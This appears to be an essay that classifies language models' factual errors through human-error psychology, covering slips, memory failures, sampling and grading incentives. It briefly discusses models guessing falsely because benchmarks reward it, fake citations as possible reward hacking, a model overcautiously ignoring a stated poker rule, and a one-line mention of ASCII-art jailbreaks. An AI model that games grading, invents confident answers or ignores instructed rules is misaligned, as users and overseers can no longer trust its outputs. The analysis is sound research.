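# Classifying the factual errors of language models with the science of human error

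## What human error research classifies, and how a language model answers a factual question

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to hold a conversation. People often ask them factual questions, and some of the answers are false. A factual error is a false statement about the world that a model presents as true; much of the literature calls it a hallucination. Researchers on human error have long classified errors by what went wrong in the mind rather than by how the result looks, because different failures need different remedies. Some authors now propose classifying the errors of language models in the same way.

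Suppose someone asks a model what year the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize, and the model answers 1963. The right year is 1964. Training may not have stored the date in the model, so it guessed a year from roughly the right period. Or perhaps the model has the date but failed to retrieve it, and would have named Hodgkin if asked who won the chemistry prize in 1964. It might also have confused her with Maria Goeppert Mayer, who shared the physics prize in 1963. Or the question may have come with a form that required a year.

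The model gives the same wrong year in every case, but the fix depends on the cause. A reference document would supply a date the model lacks. Rewording the question might help the model retrieve a date it has learned, and mentioning chemistry and insulin might keep it from confusing Hodgkin with Goeppert Mayer. If the model had no date to enter in a required field, the simplest fix is to make the field optional.

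### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason based his classification of human error on intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) asks of any unwanted act whether the person meant to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether the plan reached its goal. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a sound plan. Someone who wants toast but switches on the kettle has made a slip, and someone who forgets to post a letter has had a lapse. In a mistake, the actions go as intended but the plan is wrong, as when a traveller uses the weekday timetable on a Sunday and arrives on time for a train that does not run. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule, as when a driver knowingly exceeds the speed limit because she is late.

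Reason's medical examples show how hard it is to tell the cause of an error from its outcome. One physician makes a slip, writing 5 milligrams instead of the intended 0.5. Another uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble. A junior doctor makes no adjustment, not knowing that kidney patients need one. All three patients get the wrong dose, but only the junior doctor would have benefited much from being taught about kidney disease.

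Safety regulators took up the scheme for this reason. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns employers that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen to people who know a task so well that they no longer need to concentrate on it. Better design helps, and the HSA, the Irish regulator, suggests standardising controls. The HSE does recommend training for mistakes, based on good procedures. Violations call for other remedies, such as dropping unworkable rules, explaining the reasons for the others and making breaches easier to detect. *Managing human reliability*, guidance from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, notes that a remedy for one type of error may do nothing for another.

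A second scheme sorts behaviour by how much thought controls it. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory who studied the operators of industrial plants, distinguished three levels in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs without conscious control, and the rider cannot say how she does it. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, such as a recipe, which the cook can recite if asked. Knowledge-based behaviour occurs in unfamiliar situations, where a person has no stored procedure to follow. She has to state a goal, form a mental model of how things work, and try out plans in her head or in reality, as she would with a strange machine that came without a manual.

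Rasmussen illustrates the shift from following rules to reasoning from knowledge with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had foreseen. Another recalled that the crew were still trying to work out which procedure applied, although nobody had written one for what was happening. The crew needed instruments that showed the state of the plant directly and enough understanding of the plant to reason without a procedure, and more drill in the existing procedures would not have saved them.

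Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) sets out how the two schemes fit together. Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level, and mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. Rule-based mistakes include the misuse of a good rule, as when a family doctor mistakes a child's meningitis for flu during a flu epidemic. The remedy for this kind of misuse is to teach the signs that the rule does not apply. Correcting a knowledge-based mistake requires information or understanding that the person lacks.

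Reason explains nearly all of these errors with one principle, which he calls under-specification. When attention, memory, knowledge or evidence falls short of what a task requires, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. In 1982, for example, a Welsh bus driver sheared the top off his double-decker under a low railway bridge, killing six people, on a route he normally drove with a single-decker. In a children's game, someone is asked a run of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then what the white of an egg is called. Most people answer "yolk" because it rhymes with the earlier answers and is strongly associated with "egg". They know what the yolk is, so a tester would be wrong to mark the answer as ignorance.

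### The form of an error, its cause and its conditions

An observer sees the form of an error, such as a missing step, a wrong number or a name in the wrong place, but not its cause. Reason gives the example of an omitted step, which looks the same in the record whether the planner never saw the need for it, the person forgot the intention before it was time to act, the person skipped it while carrying out the plan, or the person failed to notice the gap when checking progress. The HSE adds that some errors are hard to put in a single category even after investigation, and that managers often misinterpret a mistake caused by poor training as a deliberate violation.

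Human reliability specialists use the term "performance shaping factors" for features of the situation that raise the chance of error. The HSE calls them "performance influencing factors" and lists interface design, distraction, time pressure, workload and morale among them. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists 20 in one of its methods for estimating operator error, covering the environment, the system, the staff and the task. These factors are not themselves types of error. Time pressure can cause a slip in one person and a bad plan in another, and Reason notes that stressors such as fatigue and noise are neither necessary nor sufficient for error.

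Working conditions matter because they are often the easiest thing to change. When British investigators collected cases of trains passing signals at danger, they found that a very large share occurred at a small number of signals. This suggests that those signals were hard to see, not that a few drivers were careless. Reason concludes that nobody can fundamentally change human cognition, but employers can change the conditions in which people work.

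### Memories that carry no label

Reason's classes suit actions best. Factual answers depend on memory, and psychologists have a more detailed account of how people fail to recall a fact or recall something false instead.

Source monitoring is judging where a remembered item came from. In the framework that Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) proposed in *Source Monitoring*, memories carry no label giving their origin. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also titled *Source Monitoring*, explain that people infer the origin from a memory's qualities, such as colours, places, emotions and traces of the effort of thinking. Memories of real events tend to have more perceptual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental work that produced them. So a person who recalls something vividly infers that she saw it. Telling what one perceived from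 what one produced oneself is a special case called reality monitoring.

People usually infer the source of a memory correctly from its qualities, but those qualities overlap between sources. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some real events. Most judgments of source are quick, but people tend to check more carefully when a mistake would matter. Someone who vividly remembers Frank at a party may then recall that Frank was out of town. Errors become more common when two sources are similar, when attention is divided, when time is short, or when the person sets a low standard for accepting a memory. On this account, the same mechanism produces accurate and inaccurate memories, so a false memory may feel no different from a true one.

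In *The Seven Sins of Memory*, the psychologist Daniel Schacter (1999) sorted memory failures into seven kinds. These include forgetting over time and inattention, but blocking, misattribution and suggestibility are the most relevant to wrong answers to factual questions.

Blocking is the temporary inability to recall something that is still in memory. Its best-studied form is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot produce a word or name but is sure of knowing it, and can sometimes give its meaning or part of its sound. People recall roughly half of the missing words within a minute or so. Because they do so without relearning the word, this is strong evidence that forgetting is not always loss. In a diary study by Reason and a colleague, more than half of the naturally occurring cases involved "ugly sisters", their term for related but wrong words that repeatedly came to mind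 instead of the right one.

In misattribution, a person remembers something but assigns it to the wrong time, place or source. Schacter gives the example of Donald Thomson, an Australian memory researcher whom a rape victim identified as her attacker. Thomson was giving a live television interview at the time of the crime, and the victim, who had been watching it just before the attack, mistook his face for the rapist's. Misattribution is easier to measure in the laboratory. People study a list of words such as candy, sour, sugar, bitter and taste, and later take a recognition test that includes "sweet", which fits the theme but was not on the list. In the experiments that Schacter reviews, participants wrongly recognised such theme words about 65 to 80 per cent of the time, as often as they recognised words they had studied, and with as much confidence.

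Suggestibility occurs when another person's misleading questions or comments plant a detail that someone later mistakes for their own memory. In one study, relatives described four childhood events to 24 participants. One event, getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented, and seven participants at first "recalled" at least part of it.

The size of such effects depends on what counts as a memory. Schacter's later review, *The seven sins of memory* (2021), discusses an experiment in which visualisation and social pressure appeared to give 70 per cent of students a false memory of having committed a crime. Other psychologists re-scored the reports and put the figure at 25 to 30 per cent. The rest of the students originally counted as having false memories had accepted the suggestion and speculated about how the crime might have happened, without any experience of remembering it. A person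 can say the same thing whether they are going along with a claim, believe it or remember it.

Finally, confabulation is primarily a clinical term for a false memory that a patient reports without intending to deceive, usually with a great feeling of rightness, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. *Stranger than Fiction* describes the case of Henry, whose frontal brain damage impaired his memory. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says, incorrectly, that they are adopted.

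The evidence goes against gap-filling as a general explanation for confabulations like Henry's, although some clinicians long held that patients fill gaps in memory to avoid embarrassment. If gaps alone produced confabulation, patients would invent answers wherever memory failed them. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reviews studies that found they do not invent answers to questions nearly everyone fails, such as what they did on 13 March 1985. Gap-filling may still explain some of the passing false remarks that patients make in conversation, but according to *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, it does not account for the spontaneous confabulations on which patients act.

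A more promising explanation is a failure to check. Turner and Coltheart (2010), in *Confabulation and delusion*, propose that an unconscious process normally tags suspect ideas and that conscious evaluation then tests them. If either stage fails, the person accepts an idea they should have rejected. An experiment in *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) fits this view. Participants judged statements such as one that said Moses took the animals onto the Ark. Healthy people who know it was Noah often accept this statement because Moses and Noah are similar. Only confabulating patients also showed an increased tendency to accept names unrelated to the story.

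### How a language model answers

None of this machinery exists in a language model by design, so the model's own steps need describing separately. A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a stretch of text and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. If *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, the probability of that token is

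*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. An answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred such rounds.

Picking a token is called sampling, and it can cause an error by itself. Suppose that each year is one token and that the model, asked about Hodgkin, gives 1964 a probability of 0.55, 1963 a probability of 0.25 and 1947 a probability of 0.20. At a temperature of 1, the software samples in those proportions, so about one run in four yields 1963 even though the correct year, 1964, has the highest probability. Halving the temperature raises the probability of 1964 to about 0.75 and lowers that of 1963 to about 0.15. If the software always takes the most probable token, it answers 1964 every time, but it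 would also repeat a wrong year every time if that year had the highest probability. Once 1963 has been picked, the model generates the rest of the answer from a text that contains the wrong year.

The scores come from the model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. In the first and longest phase of training, a program shows the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty and a confident right one almost none. "Correct" here means only that the token was the one in the text. The model learns facts as a by-product, because predicting the text of encyclopedias well requires picking up much of what is in them. Information held in the weights is called stored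 knowledge, or parametric knowledge in many papers. The model has no separate table of facts and no systematic record of which documents it learned them from.

The other place a model can find information is its context window, the text it can take in at one time. This holds the operator's instructions, the user's question, any supplied documents, and the answer so far. Many current models also write reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the context. A fact in the context has a great practical advantage over a fact in the weights, because a person can check whether it is there.

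Engineers make use of this by connecting a model to a search engine or document store. The system finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the context before the model replies. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, a confusing name in this field because "retrieval" here means searching outside files, not recalling a fact from the model's weights. Errors can still occur if the search returns the wrong passage or the model contradicts the right one.

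A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with five more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on examples of good replies and then reward the replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Post-training shapes the model's tone and obedience. It also shapes abstention (declining to answer or saying that one does not know), which matters for factual errors. The model generates "I don't know" as it does any other string of tokens, based on its probability. When asked for a year, it will give that reply if training and context have made it more likely than a year, whether or not its weights store the year.

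### Retrieval failure, conflation and fabrication

Three proposed mechanisms for factual errors in language models have counterparts in the research on people. The simplest alternative explanation to all three is an encoding failure, in which training never stored the fact in the model's weights, so no question could elicit it.

In a retrieval failure, which some papers call a recall failure, the model's weights store the fact but the question does not elicit it. The comparable human error is blocking. A model would show this pattern if it gave the wrong year for Hodgkin's Nobel Prize in Chemistry but correctly named her when asked who won the prize in 1964.

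Conflation, which resembles misattribution, is an error in which a model gives the details of one person, thing or fact to another. For example, a model might say that Dorothy Hodgkin won her Nobel Prize in 1963, the year Maria Goeppert Mayer won hers. A wrong year will nearly always be the right year for somebody else, so classifying an error as conflation requires evidence of where the wrong detail came from.

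Fabrication means making a specific claim with no stored or supplied information behind it. The proposal is that models fabricate under pressure, meaning any feature of the task that penalizes or prevents admitting ignorance, such as a required field, an order to finish, or a user who keeps insisting on an answer. Pressure in this sense is a performance shaping factor. It makes a wrong answer more likely but doesn't determine the type of error. A required field could just as well lead the model to enter a partly retrieved date or a date that belongs to someone else.

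The categories can also overlap. A single error can be both a retrieval failure and a conflation, because the first describes what happened to the right answer and the second describes the source of the wrong one. For example, Goeppert Mayer's 1963 may be an "ugly sister", a wrong answer that blocks retrieval of the right one, 1964. Fabrication and retrieval failure are harder to combine, since fabrication requires that the model store nothing relevant and retrieval failure requires that it store the fact. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find out what the weights contain by some means other than the question that produced the error.

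## The case for and against carrying human categories over to models

Most classifications of model errors describe the false text but not its cause. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out the two usual distinctions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the model's input, while an extrinsic one conflicts with the training data or with reality. Factuality concerns whether a statement is true, and faithfulness whether it keeps to the input. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a model's summary says they rejected it, the error is intrinsic, and a reader can confirm it by comparing the summary with the article. The labels are less informative when a question comes with no article. A model that dates Dorothy Hodgkin's 1964 Nobel Prize to 1963 has made an extrinsic error of factuality whether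 it never stored the year, failed to retrieve it or gave the year of Maria Goeppert Mayer's prize instead.

### Proposals to rename hallucinations

The psychological proposals began with an objection to the term "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) therefore prefer the clinical term "confabulation". Confabulation often accompanies damage to the brain's right hemisphere, which on their account leaves the left hemisphere to produce confident, over-literal narratives unchecked. In their analogy, a person who reviews a model's output would stand in for the missing right hemisphere.

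"Confabulation" may well be a better term than "hallucination", but applying it to every error doesn't distinguish errors that need a source document from those that need a reworded question or a field the model can leave blank. Having a person check the output is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the neuroanatomy.

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, proposed six labels for language models' errors: source amnesia, the recency effect, the availability heuristic, suggestibility, cognitive dissonance and confabulation. They illustrate most of these with one conversation each. Their example of source amnesia comes from Meta's Llama 2, which described detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then cited a paper that does not exist. Their example of suggestibility comes from Google's Bard, which solved a calculus problem correctly but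 retracted the answer when the user wrongly questioned it. For confabulation, they asked ChatGPT for the loss function of YOLOv4, an image-recognition system, and it wrongly replied that the original paper did not give one.

These examples could easily be given other labels. The invented paper on detritivores could also illustrate confabulation, and the YOLOv4 answer might be a retrieval failure, since the YOLOv4 paper came out before ChatGPT's training data ended. Berberette and colleagues acknowledge that their labels overlap, and they also count outputs that fit no other label as confabulation. They define confabulation as output generated with the "intention" of fulfilling the user's request, though they say they mean "intention" only as a metaphor. They did not ask anyone to sort new errors by the six labels, or compare how a remedy worked on different kinds of error, so their 2024 list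 is best read as a set of hypotheses.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, keep the word "confabulation" but use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They distinguish these errors from learned misconceptions, falsehoods that earn a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. This sense is much easier to measure than the clinical one, because a researcher can repeat the question and compare the answers. But it does not match the categories used here. A model that gives 1964 as the year of Dorothy Hodgkin's Nobel Prize in half its runs and other years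 in the rest would be confabulating in this sense, though it has evidently stored something about the right year.

*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (2026) rejects the whole vocabulary, arguing that "hallucination" implies perception, while "confabulation" and "bullshit" imply agency and a motive. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) defends the comparison with a theory that the brain constantly weighs its expectations against incoming evidence and hallucinates when it gives expectations too much weight. Whisper, a speech transcription program, makes a similar error when the audio is unclear and it relies on patterns from its training, writing words nobody spoke. The paper concedes that Whisper does not perform the inference that the theory attributes to brains.

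The Whisper example also fits what Reason calls under-specification, in which the mind falls back on familiar responses. This similarity is a reason to compare people with models, but it does not support any particular way of dividing model errors, because under-specification applies to nearly every kind of human error.

A mapping between human and model errors has to state where each match fails:

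| Human class | Candidate error in a model | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: a sound plan carried out wrongly | Sampling yields 1963 although 1964 has the highest probability | The software made a random draw; there was no plan for it to depart from |
| Lapse: a forgotten step | A model skips an instruction from early in a long task | The instruction is often still in the context window, word for word |
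| Rule-based mistake: a good rule in the wrong case | A model gives the standard answer to a puzzle that someone has altered | The weights hold no list of rules in which to look up the one that applied |
| Knowledge-based mistake: a wrong plan in an unfamiliar situation | A model guesses after an encoding failure | A person has to reason afresh; a model may produce the guess just as it produces a stored fact |
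| Violation: a deliberate breach of a rule | A model names a date despite an instruction to answer only if it knows | The text does not establish that the breach was deliberate |
| Blocking: a word that will not come | Retrieval failure | A person on the verge of recall feels sure of knowing the word; a model may give no such sign |
| Misattribution: a memory assigned to the wrong source | Conflation | A person met the detail on some occasion; the weights keep no systematic record of documents |
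| Suggestibility: a planted detail that becomes a memory | A model repeats a false detail from the question | The conversation leaves the weights unchanged |
| Confabulation, in the clinical sense | Fabrication | Patients do not invent answers wherever memory fails them |

Human categories of memory error are more promising for models than categories of action error. An experimenter can compare what a model stores with what it answers, although this may be hard in practice. The experimenter would also need to know what the model was trying to do to recognise a slip or a violation.

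### Errors without a stated intention

Reason classifies errors by what the person meant to do. The physician's error of writing 5 milligrams counts as a slip only because she intended to write 0.5. When a model answers "1963" without stating an intention, the answer alone doesn't show whether the error is a slip.

A spreadsheet, like a chatbot's answer, is a finished product, and researchers who study spreadsheet errors ran into the same difficulty. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) warns that errors of planning and memory leave few traces in the finished file, so an inspector who sees only the file may miss most of them. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) calls for testing whether Reason's classes can be applied reliably to finished spreadsheets.

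One way around the problem is to have the model write down its plan first. Wang (2026) tried this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* with language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. Before each move, the model had to write its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Pot odds are the chance of winning at which a player breaks even by staying in. A player who must pay 10 chips to compete for a pot of 50 breaks even at 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call, which means matching the bet. For each decision, a program simulated 500 deals to estimate the true chance of winning, then used that estimate to work out the move to compare with the model's.

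Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, made 653 wrong moves for which all four lines were readable. In 37.8% of them, its estimated chance of winning was off by more than 0.15. In another 33.4%, it wrote the right rule and plausible inputs, but its decision did not follow from them. The remaining 28.8% were close calls. In one case of the second kind, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, because 0.42 is well above 0.217, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

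The moves alone would not have revealed this division, which affects the choice of remedy. A calculator for the odds would help with wrong inputs but not with a rule that the model writes out and then ignores. The mix of errors also depends on the model. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, only 8.4% of errors were misapplied rules and 51.5% were wrong inputs.

All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious, whereas trouble comparing two numbers should have produced errors in both directions. When Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

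It is unclear which of Reason's classes these errors belong to. Haiku may have slipped into a cautious habit, or its stated reason for calling may make the move more like a violation. A firmer instruction could help in either case. Wang's prompt also supplied the wording of the rule, so the study compares Haiku's decisions with an instruction it copied out, not with its own plan. Earlier experiments that Wang cites also found that written reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision.

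The closest thing to a slip would be an action that contradicts the decision the model just stated. This happened in 0.7% of Haiku's cases. Searching free text for phrases such as "should raise" gave 26.4% instead, largely because the search counted moves that the model had mentioned but rejected. A careless measurement could make slips look like a major type of error.

With factual questions, there are fewer written steps to compare with the answer. A model could state which person and prize a question is about, write the year, and then enter the year in a form. If the two years differed, the mismatch would resemble a slip. But if the model wrote 1963 both times, the written steps would not show where that year came from.

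### Errors from statistics and from grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation that relies on no psychology beyond an analogy with students taking an exam. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They trace such errors first to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and then to how developers grade models.

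The argument about pretraining compares generating statements with judging them. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. Suppose someone uses the model as a judge, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Half the test statements are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Then

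error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where the error rate is the share of false statements among those the model generates. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and the probability that they have in the source of the training text.

For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model, used as a judge, rejects them all. Half of the test statements are true, so it misjudges 1/2 of the statements. No probability exceeds the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual rate is 364/365.

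Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could reduce its training penalty by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large *δ* and predict text very badly. The result holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues show that after pretraining, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who saw that when many items in a sample appear only once, there are many others not yet seen. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear repeatedly in the training data.

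Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten influential benchmarks that the team reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that even a random guess beats abstention on multiple-choice questions, but on open questions guessing helps only if the model has at least some information.

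A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. Adding *pt* to both sides gives *p* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t*.

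For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 75% the expected score is zero. A model that is 55% sure of 1964 should answer if there is no penalty, but with a 3-point penalty its expected score is 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.8, so it should abstain, even though 1964 is right.

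Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested such rules on four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. They added the scoring rule to each of 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

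### Whether a model can do anything but guess

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that "guessing" presupposes an alternative, which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lacks because it has to produce a next token. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model knows anything, and "I don't know" is one more learned pattern. They conclude that only an outside check can prevent factual errors, and point to their own system, which compares claims with a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails that check.

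"I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, but whether a model produces it can still depend on what the model has stored. In the 2026 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%, so about 43% of its answers were right. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. It answered a further 62% of the questions, but the share of questions it answered correctly rose by only about 6 points, which implies that roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right.

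GPT-5-mini had therefore been abstaining mostly when it would have been wrong. The incentive account requires only that whatever produced the abstentions carried information about accuracy, and it did. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer wrong answers after training that rewarded "I don't know". The success of an outside database shows that outside checks can work, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

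A related dispute is whether factual errors are inevitable. Cossio presents a mathematical proof that every computable model answers some questions wrongly. The proof assumes that each question has a single correct output, so abstaining counts as a failure unless it happens to be that output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true because OpenAI does not count abstaining as an error.

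The claim that training incentives cause false answers is still hard to prove. A model may answer falsely because it lacks the ability to do better, because training rewarded it for guessing, or both. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate these causes by requesting citations, and concluded that reward might be the cause but that obedience to the request could explain the same results.

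### How much the statistical account explains

Kalai and colleagues explain fabrication well. Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge where facts were rare or absent in the training data, and grading makes the model more likely to guess a specific answer than to admit ignorance. In human reliability terms, grading is a performance shaping factor during the model's development, and an instruction to make a best guess is another during the conversation.

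The threshold explains much less about retrieval failure and conflation. It determines whether a model with a given confidence should answer, but it doesn't explain why the model's confidence in the correct year, 1964, is low or why its wrong answer is 1963 rather than 1947. The same scoring rule applies whether the model is unsure because it never stored the year or because the question doesn't prompt the model to retrieve it.

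According to Kalai and colleagues, the rarity of facts does not explain why models have often produced false references. Published works usually appear many times in the training data, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does, and they put this under "poor models". That category also includes errors in counting letters, which arise because models process tokens rather than single letters. A network that mixes up two titles and one that cannot produce a title it has stored would both count as poor models, so the human categories could still help to divide this group.

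The statistical account and the human categories therefore compete only in part. The categories would be unnecessary if a fact's frequency and the model's confidence were enough to predict which errors occur and which remedies correct them. But if errors about equally rare facts, made with equal confidence, responded to different remedies, frequency and confidence would not explain the difference.

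### The argument that AI mistakes are unlike human ones

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, doubt that human experience of error transfers to AI at all. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit they don't know calculus. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's errors are scattered across topics and stated with full confidence, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

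Whether models err in the same ways as people matters because people have designed their safeguards around human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because concentration fades, and surgical teams count their instruments. A model does not get bored, so rotation would not help. But a user can ask a model the same question twenty times in different words and compare the answers, a check few people would tolerate.

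The essay gives examples but no measurements of how errors cluster, and later evidence weakens its description. If models miss obscure birthdays and get capitals right, their errors cluster by how often a fact appeared in the training data. A user cannot see that frequency, so the errors may look random. GPT-5-mini also sometimes abstains, which shows that a model's errors can come with admissions of ignorance.

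Schneier and Sanders also list similarities between model and human errors. Small changes in wording affect models' answers, just as they affect people's answers to opinion polls. Models tend to give familiar answers, such as "America" instead of a more exotic place, and may miss facts in the middle of long documents. But some models have complied with dangerous requests written in ASCII art, a trick that would not fool a person.

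How strange an error looks does not show whether a familiar mechanism produced it. Answering "yolk" for the white of an egg would look bizarre to someone who had not heard the rhyming questions that came before. The essay is a stronger objection to assuming that errors with the same label have the same remedy. For example, calling a model's error a lapse does not show that a checklist will prevent it.

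### Four tests for a taxonomy

A classification by cause should meet four tests before anyone relies on it. One is that people who apply it independently to the same errors should mostly agree, and more often than they would by chance. If one reader calls the invented paper on detritivores source amnesia and another calls it confabulation, nobody can use the labels to choose a repair. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because readers can agree perfectly on labels that describe an error's wording and not its cause.

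Kinds of error should also differ on some measure that wasn't used to define them. If a researcher defines retrieval failures as errors that disappear when someone rewords the question, the fact that rewording fixes them is not evidence for the category. The category would have support if these errors also differed from others in how often the facts appeared in training, or in the model's internal activity while it answered.

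The kind of error should also predict which remedy works. Rewording the question should correct a larger share of retrieval failures than of fabrications, and making a field optional should do the reverse. A reduction in errors overall is not enough, since giving the model a good document might correct every kind.

Finally, the human labels should improve on the division between stored and missing knowledge. With that division, a user can already decide whether to supply a missing fact or reword the question to retrieve a stored one. The label "conflation" would add to this if errors that borrow a detail from someone else could be corrected by a different cue than other errors on stored facts. In Hodgkin's case, mentioning chemistry would have to correct the error where a neutral rewording did not.

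## Evidence for retrieval failure from rephrasing, cueing and extra reasoning

Studies from 2026 tested three ways to help a model retrieve a stored answer it had failed to give: showing it the text it probably learned the fact from, supplying the start of the answer, and letting it write some reasoning first. Each method recovers many answers, but it is harder to tell how many the model had stored and how many it guessed with the extra help.

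### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. In their title, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a failure to reach a fact it did store.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two prompts test whether a model has stored it. The first gives the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" for the model to continue, and the second gives the same text and asks for the bassist's name. Four questions leave out the passage. Two ask who the bassist was, once in Wikipedia's wording and once in everyday wording. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed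 with the three musicians. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The score for a question is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Evasive answers and answers at the wrong level of detail do not count either way, so three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four that the grader set aside give a score of 0.75. A model passes a question if it scores above 0.5.

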